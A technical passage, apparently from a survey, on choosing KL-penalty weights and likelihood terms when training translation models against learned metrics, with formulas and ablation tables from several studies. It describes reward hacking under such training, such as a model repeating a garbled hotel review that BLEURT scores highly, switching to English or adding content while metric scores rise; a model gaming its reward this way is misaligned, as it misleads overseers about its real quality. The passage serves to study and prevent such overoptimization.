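The log-ratio in the reward and the two loss versions have nearly the same effect while the policy is close to the reference model. Tang and Munos likewise found that the correct gradient matters most when the divergence is large. When an output has become far too probable, the usual GRPO penalty lowers its log-probability with a gradient coefficient of at most β, however improbable the output is under the reference model. Putting the same estimator in the reward is worse, because it lowers the probability of outputs that are already less probable than under the reference model, so the policy keeps drifting further away.

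In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared all four combinations of estimator and placement by training two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on math problems.

| Estimator | Placement | Correct gradient on average | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| Log-ratio | Loss | No | Unstable |
| r − log r − 1 | Reward | No | Collapsed |
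| r − log r − 1 | Loss | No | Stable |

The correct version also produced better models, on math and on science questions outside the training task. However, the reward was an exact check of the final answer, which leaves much less to exploit than a learned metric, so the results are good evidence about stability but weak evidence about protection against metric exploitation.

A developer who wants the penalty in the loss can use half the squared log-ratio. Tang and Munos point out that this is a biased estimate of the KL divergence but gives the correct gradient when differentiated. Most code also computes the penalty token by token and ignores how one token affects the divergence of later ones. If a translation's first word leads the model to produce strange text, the penalty applies to the strange text but not to that first word. A penalty in the reward can also penalize the first word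 if the code sums the log-ratios over the rest of the output.

### Inverting r

It is easy to write the ratio upside down. With $u=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in place of $r$, the average over the policy's outputs becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u-\log u-1]=\big(1+\chi^2\big)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}-1=\chi^2-D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

because the average of $u$ is one plus the chi-squared divergence, and the average of $\log u$ is the KL divergence. In the two-translation example this is 1.78 − 0.51 = 1.27, about two and a half times the KL divergence that the code was supposed to measure.

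Differentiating the inverted version in the loss removes the KL part as well, leaving the gradient of half the chi-squared divergence. This is the penalty whose optimum rises linearly with the score, so the mistake protects more strongly against improbable outputs than the intended formula does. It also makes training unstable, because a token that has become 1,000 times as probable as under the reference model contributes 999 to the table above and can dominate a whole batch.

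Garcia-Estrada and colleagues print the formula this way round. If their code matches it, their values of β aren't comparable with those of systems that use the standard ratio.

### How normalization changes β

GRPO divides the metric scores by the group's standard deviation σ but leaves a penalty in the loss as it is. For one source sentence, training therefore trades $R/\sigma$ against $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. Multiplying both by σ gives the weight in the metric's own units:

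$$\beta_{\text{effective}}=\beta\,\sigma$$

In the example, σ is 0.026, so a nominal β of 0.01 acts as a weight of 0.00026. D won the reranking of the same four candidates at any weight below 0.0019. Matching a reranking weight of 0.01 would take a nominal β of about 0.38. This calculation assumes a penalty with the correct gradient, and the usual GRPO penalty is even weaker against improbable outputs.

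Normalization keeps the balance between the metric and the penalty the same if a developer replaces a metric that runs from 0 to 1 with one that runs from 0 to 100, because σ grows by the same factor. The drawback is that σ differs between sentences, as it did when standardizing each candidate list separately. When all the translations of a sentence are about equally good, σ is small, so the penalty has almost no effect and tiny differences in the metric count as much as large ones do for other sentences.

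Rewards for things other than quality can instead increase the effective β. *MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives an output a reward of −3 if it breaks the required format, and otherwise 1 plus the metric score. If seven of eight outputs score 1.7 and one breaks the format, σ is about 1.55. That is 60 times the value in the example, so the effective β for that sentence is also 60 times as large.

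The effective weight also changes during training. As a policy becomes more certain, its samples become more alike, σ shrinks, and the penalty weakens. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues observed this on Tibetan. Over 10,000 training steps, the scores within each group converged until the advantages mostly reflected noise, and the translations' score on chrF++, a version of chrF that also compares words, fell below 2 points. The best earlier checkpoint of the smaller model had scored about 2.5 points higher than the untrained model. Half of the reward came from CometKiwi, which barely distinguished good Tibetan translations from bad ones. On translations of deliberately varied quality, its absolute correlation with the quality rank was only 0.12, compared with more than 0.8 for every other language.

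One remedy is to put the penalty in the reward before normalizing. The code then divides both the score and the penalty by σ, so β still sets their relative weight and σ affects only the size of the update. Another is to drop the division by σ, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes.

### Adjusting β to reach a target KL

Instead of fixing β, a developer can choose how far the policy may move and let the training code find the weight. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) introduced this for language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, with the log-ratio in the reward. After each batch, the code compares the measured KL divergence with the target:

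$$e=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}-D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta\,(1+0.1\,e)$$

If the target is 6 nats and the measured value is 9, the relative error is 0.5. The clip reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that rate, doubling β takes 35 batches. The slow adjustment keeps noise in the KL estimate from causing large swings in β.

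A KL target in nats is easier to reuse across metrics than a value of β. It can also be roughly compared with reranking, where best-of-200 moves at most 4.3 nats from the reference model. If σ shrinks and the policy starts to drift, the controller raises β.

The controller has three weaknesses. The divergence adds up over tokens, so a target that suits single sentences is too strict for paragraphs. The controller also can't compensate for a faulty penalty. With the log-ratio in the loss, for example, raising β only adds noise, so β could grow without reducing the divergence. Finally, someone still has to pick the target, which raises the same problem of judging quality without relying on the optimized metric.

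### Values of β in recent translation systems

Several recent systems train without a KL penalty. Feng and colleagues set β to zero because they found that the penalty restricted the length of the model's responses. *RIVAL* states its objective with a limit on the KL divergence but trains with β = 0. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) switched the penalty off when using reinforcement learning to train a reward model that ranks a group of translations jointly, and their translation training uses largely the same settings. *PEGRL* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to translate and to correct its own drafts, but doesn't state a coefficient.

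| System | Starting model | Reward | β | Other restraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B | CometKiwi, BLEU or both, plus format | 0 | BLEU, in two versions |
| *RIVAL* | Qwen2.5, 7B | Reward model, with or without predicted BLEU | 0 | Reward model retrained each round |
| Garcia-Estrada and colleagues | NLLB-200, 600M and 1.3B | CometKiwi and LaBSE | 0.001 | Small adapters, best checkpoint |
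| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7B | Joint ranking of the group | Apparently 0 | Extra training on good samples |
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B | CometKiwi plus chrF++ or BLEU | Not stated | Reward of −1 for overlong or repetitive output |

Yang and colleagues give the usual reason for setting the KL penalty to zero. They follow recent practice in training reasoning models, where removing the penalty lets a model explore more ways of reasoning. That practice comes largely from math and programming, where a program can check the answer. It transfers poorly to a learned metric because a policy can score well on the metric without translating well.

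These systems have other restraints, but few of them tie the policy to the reference model. *GRRM* adds a training term that raises the log-probability of sampled translations with positive advantages. The term uses the policy's own probabilities, so if the reward model scores a bad translation too highly, the term makes that translation more likely.

Yang and colleagues also show how much results can depend on the reward model. They trained the same starting model with five different rewards and had a language model judge the translations from English into seven European languages. The score rose from 65.7 to 83.9 with their own reward model and to 75.4 with CometKiwi. It fell to 8.2 with a reward model that graded each translation separately after writing out its reasoning, because the policy tended to answer in English whatever the target language. None of these runs tested whether a KL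 penalty would have prevented this drop.

*RIVAL* started from a similar failure. Its first reward model distinguished GPT-4o's subtitle translations from a weaker model's 99.5% of the time. During training, the policy learned to add content that wasn't in the source, and the reward kept rising while GPT-4o's assessment first improved and then worsened. Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest translations helped, but a second round of retraining lowered the average GPT-4o rating from 3.68 to 3.53 out of 4, while the CometKiwi score rose slightly.

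On English–Chinese news, the same method raised CometKiwi in successive rounds while BLEU fell from 33.3 to 31.7 and then 30.1. When the reward model also predicted BLEU, both metrics rose, and BLEU reached 39.4. A second signal can evidently limit some of the drift that a KL penalty would otherwise have to prevent, although learning to predict BLEU requires reference translations.

### The NLLB-200 ablation

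Two translation studies have varied β, and both found that it had little effect on quality. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, a translation model for 200 languages, with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05. The reward averaged CometKiwi with LaBSE, which measures how similar the source and the translation are in meaning. The four settings differed by at most 0.19 chrF++ points for Basque and 0.61 for Traditional Chinese, where β = 0 scored highest (19.20) and β = 0.001 scored lowest (18.59).

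They conclude that the adapters restrict the policy enough without a KL term. That is plausible for these runs, because the adapters changed only two kinds of matrices in the model's attention layers and everything else stayed frozen. But the result gives a developer who trains all of a model's weights little reason to drop the penalty.

The scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run. The researchers evaluated the model on 100 sentences every 50 training steps, so a run that improved and then deteriorated would be scored at its peak. This is early stopping, and it can hide the damage that a penalty is supposed to prevent. On Tibetan, the best checkpoint was good but the final model was useless, even with a KL penalty (β = 0.001). On Spanish-to-Yoruba translation, the best checkpoint was 0.11 points better than the untrained model, and the final model was 3.43 points worse. The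 researchers didn't vary β for either language, so it is unclear whether 0.05 would have prevented the decline.

Even with β = 0, the reference model may still have constrained the policy, because the clipped ratio in the paper's formulas compares the policy with the reference model instead of with the policy that produced the samples. Raising the probability of an output with a positive advantage would then stop improving the objective once the output was 20% more probable than under the reference model. This clipping acts only on outputs that the policy samples, and it didn't prevent the Tibetan run from failing.

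The study includes a small human evaluation of the main system, which uses β = 0.001. For each of four languages, annotators compared about 50 of its translations with those of the untrained model, without knowing which was which. Each sentence had only one annotator.

| Language | chrF++ gain | Preferred trained model | Preferred untrained model | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | 3.94 | 68% | 8% | 24% |
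| Bengali | 1.98 | 20% | 31% | 49% |
| Turkish | 0.91 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Polish | 0.41 | 35% | 41% | 24% |

Only the Chinese result differs clearly from chance. NLLB-200 often confuses Traditional with Simplified Chinese, so some of that gain may come from using the right script. For the other languages, training didn't noticeably harm the translations, but annotators saw no improvement either. The evaluation didn't compare different values of β.

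### The MT-R1-Zero ablation

Feng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before translating, using CometKiwi as the metric reward. They compared training without a KL penalty (β = 0) to training with a penalty weight of β = 0.01, and ran the experiment three times. Without the penalty, responses got shorter and then longer again. CometKiwi scores improved about equally in both settings.

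The effect on length is unsurprising, because the penalty covers the reasoning as well as the translation. A model can change its reasoning style a great deal without changing how it translates, and the penalty still discourages that change. A developer who mainly wants to protect the translation could apply the penalty only to the translation tokens.

The finding on quality is harder to interpret, since CometKiwi was both the reward and the yardstick. If the penalty prevented metric exploitation, CometKiwi would be the last metric to reveal it. The main results, all with β = 0, show why other metrics matter. These are the English–Chinese scores of the 7-billion-parameter models:

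| Reward | BLEU | CometKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| CometKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| CometKiwi and BLEU | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

Training on CometKiwi alone lowered BLEU by eight points. Some of that drop may reflect good but freer translations. XCOMET rose by more than nine points, but it comes from the same family of metrics as CometKiwi and may share its errors. The 3-billion-parameter model gained BLEU when trained on CometKiwi alone, but it started from a very low 15.90. Without human ratings or a BLEU score for the run with β = 0.01, we can't tell whether the penalty reduced the drop or whether the translations got worse.

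The penalty in this comparison was also probably very weak. It used the estimator $r-\log r-1$ in the loss, which never pushes an overproduced output down by more than β. With β = 0.01, that push is at most a hundredth of the push from a typical advantage of about 1. A more informative test would put the log-ratio in the reward, try penalty weights up to one that stops CometKiwi scores from improving, and have people rate the final translations.

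### Penalties and early stopping

The idea that early stopping can replace a KL penalty goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimized a policy against a small model and tracked how both models scored the policy as it moved away from its starting point. The large model's score rose and then fell, while the small model's kept rising.

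At a given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the policy's score on the small model but not on the large one. The penalty only made the policy stop sooner on the same curve of large-model score against KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues likened to early stopping. They cautioned that the result could be sensitive to the training settings and left the penalty out of their other reinforcement learning experiments.

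Later work is more favorable to the penalty, at least when combined with other measures. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues used a similar setup but optimized cautiously against several reward models at once. Adding a small KL penalty prevented overoptimization without lowering performance. The chat experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues is compatible with either view, because stopping training at the right time might also have achieved the small gain they found at the best KL weight.

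To stop training at the right moment, a developer must measure quality repeatedly during training with something more trustworthy than the reward. With a KL penalty, the developer needs such a measurement only to choose β, and the penalty can keep working without further monitoring. A penalty can also affect some sentences and not others, whereas stopping ends useful learning everywhere. This matters for a multilingual system, in which the quality of Tibetan output may collapse while Basque is still improving. A penalty can also have benefits unrelated to reward exploitation. Shah and colleagues found that it can stabilize training on outputs sampled from an outdated version of the policy.

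Evidence from human evaluation comes from summarization. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) rewarded summaries according to an entailment model, which predicts whether the source document supports a statement. This reward can be exploited because a summary that copies one sentence or contains hardly any information is very likely to be consistent with the document. The researchers varied the strength of the KL penalty and examined how greater consistency traded off against informativeness and new wording.

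In the human evaluation, the trained models' summaries were considerably more faithful to the document than those of models without this training. They were also more concise and covered the important points better. A learned reward combined with a KL penalty can therefore produce improvements that people notice, but this comparison can't separate the penalty's effect from the reward's. The best penalty weight for summarization also isn't a guide to β for COMET, because an entailment model and a translation metric miss different errors.

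## Likelihood terms in minimum risk training and preference training

A KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model, whereas a likelihood term in the training loss rewards the policy for assigning high probability to particular texts. Those texts can be human translations or the candidates that scored highest on the metric, and the choice affects which failures the term protects against.

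### Minimum risk training

Minimum risk training (MRT) starts from a translation model that has already been through ordinary training. The model produces a list of candidates for each source sentence, and the metric assigns each one a cost $\Delta$, such as one minus its score. The loss is the average cost, weighted by the model's own probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}}=\sum_{y}Q(y)\,\Delta(y),\qquad Q(y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y'\mid x)}$$

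Both sums run over the candidate list. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one prevents the model from reducing the loss by making every candidate less probable.

In the earlier invented example, candidates A (faithful), B (a good paraphrase) and C (number missing) have rescaled probabilities of 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%, and the average cost is 0.178. An update raises a candidate's log-probability in proportion to its rescaled probability times how far its cost is below that average, so it raises B's about 13 times as strongly as C's. But C has the lowest cost, so a model trained on these three candidates for long enough would end up producing only C.

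A mixed loss adds the ordinary training loss as a restraint:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$ is the negative log-likelihood of the human translation. At λ = 1 the model trains on the metric alone, and at λ = 0 it continues its ordinary training. In neural translation, combining the two goes back to Google's 2016 system, which was trained on both the likelihood of human translations and a sentence-level reward.

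### Human translations or the reference model

The likelihood loss penalizes a policy for giving human translations too little probability, whereas the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model by penalizing text that is improbable under that model.

Suppose a policy outputs the same stock sentence half the time, whatever the source, and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Every human translation becomes half as probable, which adds only 0.69 nats to the likelihood loss. If the stock sentence has a log-probability of −60 under the reference model, the KL divergence is about 29 nats.

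Even the smaller likelihood penalty can outweigh the metric gain from the stock sentence. If the stock sentence scores 0.1 higher than ordinary translations, using it half the time raises the average score by 0.05. At λ = 0.6, this lowers the mixed loss by 0.03, while the likelihood term raises it by 0.28. However, some code averages the log-likelihood over tokens. For a 25-token translation, the likelihood term would then add only 0.011, so using the stock sentence would lower the mixed loss overall. A value of λ from one system may therefore give much weaker protection in another.

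The likelihood loss needs no second model in memory, but it needs human translations and pulls the policy toward them even where they are poor. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) compared human translations from a standard dataset with the output of ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model. A large version of CometKiwi scored ALMA's translation higher 73% of the time when translating into English and 42% when translating out of English. These are only metric scores, but the paper also shows a human translation that omits part of its source.

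### The hotel review that BLEURT scored highly

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used MRT to look for flaws in metrics. They first trained small translation models in six directions by ordinary likelihood. They then continued training on one metric at a time, with 12 beam search candidates per sentence, and kept the checkpoint with the highest score on that metric. The table shows how far three metrics moved from their starting values when BLEURT was the target. (This version of COMET can go below zero, so it can fall by more than 100%.)

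| Direction | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| English–Chinese | +29.0% | −96.8% | −349% |
| English–Finnish | +2.2% | −51.2% | −8.0% |
| German–English | +0.4% | −1.3% | +2.6% |
| Chinese–English | +1.7% | −7.1% | +12.0% |
| Finnish–English | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.0% |

The English–German model's BLEU fell from 28.4 to zero after minimum risk training. The trained model translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences as the same garbled German hotel review, which praised the location and the helpful staff. For another 386 sentences, it produced a version that differed only in one capital letter. BLEURT, which is meant to compare a translation with a human one, gave this review 0.87 when the human translation was "123" and 0.90 when it was the single letter "a".

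The training data contained many hotel reviews, and Yan and colleagues think this made such sentences easy for the model to produce. They suggest that BLEURT fails to penalize these sentences because its own training data came partly from the same kind of corpus.

Training on likelihood alone was no safer. BARTScore rates a translation by the probabilities that a separate language model assigns to it. Training a German-to-English model on BARTScore led it to produce long strings of "Mallorca!" and reduced BLEU to almost zero. Training on COMET didn't cause a collapse in any translation direction, although it lowered BLEU by 15% for English–German.

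Yan and colleagues then tried the mixed loss on the English–German BLEURT run. The more weight they gave to likelihood, the less the other metrics fell. The best results came at λ = 0.6 and λ = 0.4, where BLEU and the embedding-based BERTScore stayed stable while the learned metrics BLEURT, COMET and UniTE rose.

This protection reduced the gain in BLEURT. MRT alone, stopped before the collapse, improved BLEURT, COMET and UniTE more than the mixed loss did, but lowered BLEU and BERTScore. The fairest comparison is between the mixed loss and MRT at that earlier point, because most of MRT's 15% gain at the end came from unusable text.

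Combining metrics also prevented the collapse. When the target was BLEURT plus COMET, the scores on COMET and UniTE rose by about 14.5%, and the model stopped repeating itself. The study gives good evidence that a likelihood loss can prevent a collapse, although it had no human evaluation and tested the mixed loss for only one metric in one direction. It didn't compare the likelihood loss with a KL penalty, so it doesn't show whether likelihood on human translations works better.

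### How β enters DPO

DPO trains on ready-made pairs, each with a preferred translation $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. It assumes that the probability of preferring $y_w$ depends on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l)=\sigma\big(R(y_w)-R(y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The closed-form optimum of KL-penalized training gives the reward as $R(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Both translations have the same source, so $\beta\log Z$ cancels in the difference. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy $\pi$ leaves a margin that involves only the two models:

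$$M=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(M)$, averaged over the pairs. The β in the margin is the KL weight from the original objective.

The connection is looser when a metric labels the pairs. Human raters sometimes disagree, which limits how large the best reward difference can be, but a metric always ranks the same translation higher, so the loss on a pair keeps falling as $M$ grows. In practice, β determines how far the policy moves before the training signal fades. For $\sigma(M)$ to reach 0.95, the two log-ratios must differ by 29 nats at β = 0.1 but only by 4.2 nats at β = 0.7.

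In DPO, a larger β still keeps the policy closer to the reference model, but β no longer has a value in metric points, because a pair gets the same preference label whether one output scores 0.001 or 0.1 higher than the other. A β tuned for reranking therefore can't be used to choose β for DPO.

### How the preferred translation can become less probable

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both translations become less probable. Suppose B is preferred to A, and the log-probabilities start at −11 for B and −8 for A. Training could raise B to −9 and lower A to −16, or it could lower B to −13 and A to −20, which makes B about seven times less probable than it was. The bracket in the formula equals 10 in both cases, so the loss is the same.

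In the second case, the lost probability goes to texts outside the pair, which could be good translations or repetitive nonsense. Online reinforcement learning has an advantage here because it scores the policy's new outputs and applies the KL penalty to them. Both translations in a pair can also lose probability when they share most of their words, because lowering the probability of a shared word affects both.

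### Varying β with BLEURT-ranked pairs

In *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much β matters. They wanted a model to produce MBR-quality translations in a single pass. For each source sentence, they sampled 8 to 32 translations from BLOOMZ, a 7.1-billion-parameter multilingual model, or from a version of it tuned for translation. They ranked the samples by MBR score with BLEURT as the similarity metric, formed pairs from the ranking, and trained the same model on them with DPO.

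For the β comparison, they trained the translation version on Chinese–English with eight samples per sentence.

| β | BLEURT | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.3 | 77.0 | 16.4 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 64.8 | 73.5 | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 76.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.7 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 16.4 |
| 0.9 | 61.8 | 77.9 | 17.6 |

BLEURT, the metric used to build the preference pairs, was highest at β = 0.3, where COMET and BLEU were well below their values before preference training. Yang and colleagues noticed repetitive output at small values of β. Raising β to 0.7 lost a third of the BLEURT gain, but brought COMET above its starting value and returned BLEU to its starting value. COMET and BLEU were still rising at 0.9, the largest value tested, so the best β for them may be higher.

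The main experiments used β = 0.7, mostly with good results. On English–Chinese, for example, the translation version gained 8.6 points of BLEURT and 4.6 points of COMET, with slightly higher BLEU. On French–English, however, a version with additional supervised training fell from 44.2 to 27.3 in BLEU and from 86.6 to 83.4 in COMET, but lost only half a point of BLEURT. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop in BLEU to translations that ran on too long. MBR decoding had barely improved this model on French–English, so the preference pairs contained little useful signal. Evidently, poorer pairs can require a larger β.

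Yang and colleagues relied on automatic metrics and on earlier human evaluations of BLEURT-based MBR decoding. Those evaluations covered reranking, not a trained policy.

### CPO: no reference model, but a likelihood term

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which Xu and colleagues introduced, changes DPO in two ways. It removes the reference model's probabilities from the margin, and it adds the negative log-likelihood of the preferred translation:

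$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)-\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$$

Removing the reference model roughly halves the memory requirement and the computation of each forward pass. It amounts to using a reference model that gives every text the same probability. The KL-penalized optimum would then be proportional to $\exp(R/\beta)$ alone, with no advantage for plausible translations, so β no longer measures closeness to the original model. Xu and colleagues prove that the new preference term is an upper bound on a DPO loss whose reference is a hypothetical ideal policy, so the proof doesn't imply that a CPO model stays near its starting point.

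The likelihood term penalizes a drop in the preferred translation's probability. In the example above, the outcome with B at −13 now has a loss four points higher than the one with B at −9. However, the metric determines which translation is preferred. If it ranks a bad translation higher, the likelihood term makes that translation more probable, whereas the human translations in the mixed MRT loss don't depend on the metric.

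Xu and colleagues started from ALMA. They collected three translations of about 2,000 sentences in each of ten directions, one each from ALMA, GPT-4 and a human. They scored each translation by averaging large versions of CometKiwi and xCOMET, paired the best with the worst, and trained small adapters with β = 0.1. The table compares the results for each loss function, averaged over five languages in each direction. Its CometKiwi scores come from the same version that helped choose the pairs.

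| Training | CometKiwi, from English | CometKiwi, into English | BLEU, from English | BLEU, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.66 | 81.50 | 31.87 | 35.82 |
| Likelihood of preferred translation only | 82.42 | 81.99 | 30.90 | 36.53 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 81.36 | 30.87 | 35.28 |
| DPO plus likelihood | 84.74 | 82.42 | Not reported | Not reported |
| CPO | 85.74 | 82.43 | 27.03 | 35.45 |

DPO alone slightly lowered scores even on the metric used to rank its preference pairs. Adding the likelihood term to DPO closed most of the gap to CPO for translation from English and nearly all of it for translation into English. Most of CPO's advantage over DPO therefore came from the likelihood term, while dropping the reference model mainly saved resources. Combining DPO with the likelihood term worked better than using either alone.

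CPO also lowered BLEU by nearly five points when translating from English. Xu and colleagues consider BLEU outdated for strong models and note that BLEURT rose by about a point. They also argue that CPO's gains are unlikely to come from metric bias, since DPO and plain fine-tuning on the same data did not raise the metric for translation from English. That argument is weak, because a more effective training method can exploit a bias that a less effective one does not.

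The human evaluation is better evidence. Four bilingual speakers rated 400 Chinese–English translations from each model on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average was 4.86 for ALMA and 5.16 for CPO. They rated CPO's translation higher in 37.5% of cases and ALMA's in 22.2%, with ties in the rest. But BLEU had fallen by only 2.2 points on Chinese–English, and no one rated the translations from English, where it fell most.

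### Does it beat fine-tuning on the best candidates?

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, repeated this setup to compare CPO with plain fine-tuning on the preferred translations. Fine-tuning uses the same likelihood term without the preference term. They kept β at 0.1 and evaluated the models with several metrics that hadn't ranked the pairs. These are the averages for translation from English, with xCOMET ranking the pairs. (Lower is better for MetricX.)

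| Training | xCOMET | CometKiwi | MetricX | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.91 | 81.17 | 1.83 | 49.49 | 28.28 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred | 92.38 | 81.67 | 1.77 | 50.28 | 28.91 |
| CPO | 92.75 | 83.60 | 1.64 | 47.69 | 25.63 |
| CPO, no human translations | 92.44 | 81.97 | 1.78 | 50.67 | 28.55 |
| CPO, human translation always preferred | 86.97 | 80.01 | 1.79 | 39.81 | 17.62 |

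Fine-tuning improved all five metrics a little. CPO improved the three learned metrics more but lowered both lexical ones. Its better MetricX score is some evidence of a real gain, since MetricX was not used to rank the pairs, but MetricX may share errors with xCOMET. There was no human evaluation to settle the disagreement between the learned and lexical metrics. For translation into English, CPO beat fine-tuning on the learned metrics without lowering chrF.

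Much of the lexical drop came from the human translations in the pairs. Without them, chrF rose above its starting value, but most of the CometKiwi gain disappeared. When the human translation was always the preferred one, CPO fell well below the untrained model on xCOMET and lost more than ten BLEU points. Fine-tuning on human translations caused no such drop and gave a BLEU of 28.73, so the preference term must have caused the harm, and the likelihood term wasn't strong enough to prevent it. The rejected translations in those pairs always came from ALMA or GPT-4, so the model may have learned to avoid anything that resembled machine output, including its own good translations.

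MetricX gave the damaged model a slightly better score than the untrained one, so a held-out learned metric can miss a serious change that a lexical metric detects.

A safer option was to take both translations in a pair from ALMA itself. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues sampled 50 translations per sentence and varied the quality of the preferred and rejected translations. In the best pairs, the preferred translation scored about 5% above ALMA's ordinary output and the rejected one about 10% below it. With these pairs, CPO reached 92.87 on xCOMET, higher than with outside translations, and chrF fell only from 49.49 to 49.11. Pairs of the model's own outputs may mostly train it to choose among texts it already produces, which would restore some of the closeness to the reference model that CPO's loss does not enforce.

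### Using model probability to choose the pairs

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CRPO*, use the reference model's probability before training starts. Their method, confidence-reward driven preference optimization, samples 64 translations per sentence and takes the one with the highest metric score as preferred. It then picks the rejected translation that maximizes

$$K\big[R(y_w)-R(y_l)\big]+\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$$

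with $K$ = 50. A second version multiplies the score difference by the difference in log-probability. Both favor pairs in which the metric prefers one translation but the model would more readily produce the other, because the model has the most to learn from these.

This is the reverse of using likelihood as a safeguard. Such pairs correct the model's mistakes when the metric is right, but train it to abandon good translations when the metric is wrong. In the invented example, C has the highest score, so it becomes the preferred translation. The formula gives 9 for rejecting A and 4 for rejecting B. The resulting pair would train the model to prefer C, which is missing the number, to the faithful translation.

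As safeguards, Cui and colleagues keep the reference model in DPO (β = 0.1) and add a likelihood term for the preferred translation with a weight of one. For the ALMA model, they also remove the marker that ends each translation from the training pairs, to avoid repeated text at the end. Both translations in a pair share this marker, so DPO raises and lowers its probability at once.

In tests with a 7-billion-parameter ALMA model, they averaged results over ten directions. COMET-22, the 2022 COMET, had no role in choosing pairs.

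| Pairs chosen by | COMET-22 |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.8559 |
| Score difference only | 0.8594 |
| Probability difference only | 0.8592 |
| Both (CRPO) | 0.8618 |

CRPO also scored 0.7497 on BLEURT, against 0.7463 for training on pairs of the best and worst translations under BLEURT-based MBR. That is a good sign, because only the competing method had optimized BLEURT. But all these measures are learned metrics. Without lexical scores or human ratings, the experiment can't rule out the kind of drift that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found.

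In the same study, keeping the reference model made almost no difference to COMET-22 scores when both losses included a likelihood term. On the same CRPO pairs, DPO with the likelihood term scored 0.8618 and CPO, which has no reference model, scored 0.8607. On the pairs of Xu and colleagues, DPO with the likelihood term scored 0.8581 and CPO scored 0.8587.

### Results from 2026

*CLewR* (2026) presents a training schedule for preference methods, including ARPO, a variant of CPO that penalizes rejected translations less when they resemble the preferred one. On English–Romanian, changing β from its value in the main ARPO run to 0.5 lowered BLEU from 38.18 to 35.62, but COMET only from 90.54 to 90.26.

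This result is hard to compare with Yang and colleagues' finding because β has a different role in methods without a reference model. In CPO, it sets the strength of the preference term relative to the likelihood term. When the two translations are about equally probable, the preference term's gradient is five times as large at β = 0.5 as at β = 0.1, although it also shrinks sooner as the gap between them grows. A larger β in CPO can therefore move the model further from its starting point early in training. Advice to raise β for safety applies to DPO but not necessarily to CPO.

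*Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) varies the metric used to rank the preference pairs. Sentence-level COMET, document-level COMET and their average gave nearly the same results, while BLEU gave noticeably worse ones. The paper acknowledges that COMET was also one of its main evaluation metrics, so it adds a GPT judge, human evaluation and metrics for coherence across sentences, all of which supported the method. People also checked the preference pairs, which is particularly useful with a CPO-style loss because its likelihood term reinforces the worse translation when a pair is mislabeled.

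## How to recognise a weight that is too low or too high

A badly chosen β is visible in the translations, but often not in the optimized metric. If β is too low, the metric keeps rising while the outputs switch language, add content or get numbers wrong. If β is too high, the outputs barely differ from the reference model's, or a reranker picks translations that are too short. Simple checks catch most of these failures, but each check misses some.

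### Wrong language, untranslated text and repetition

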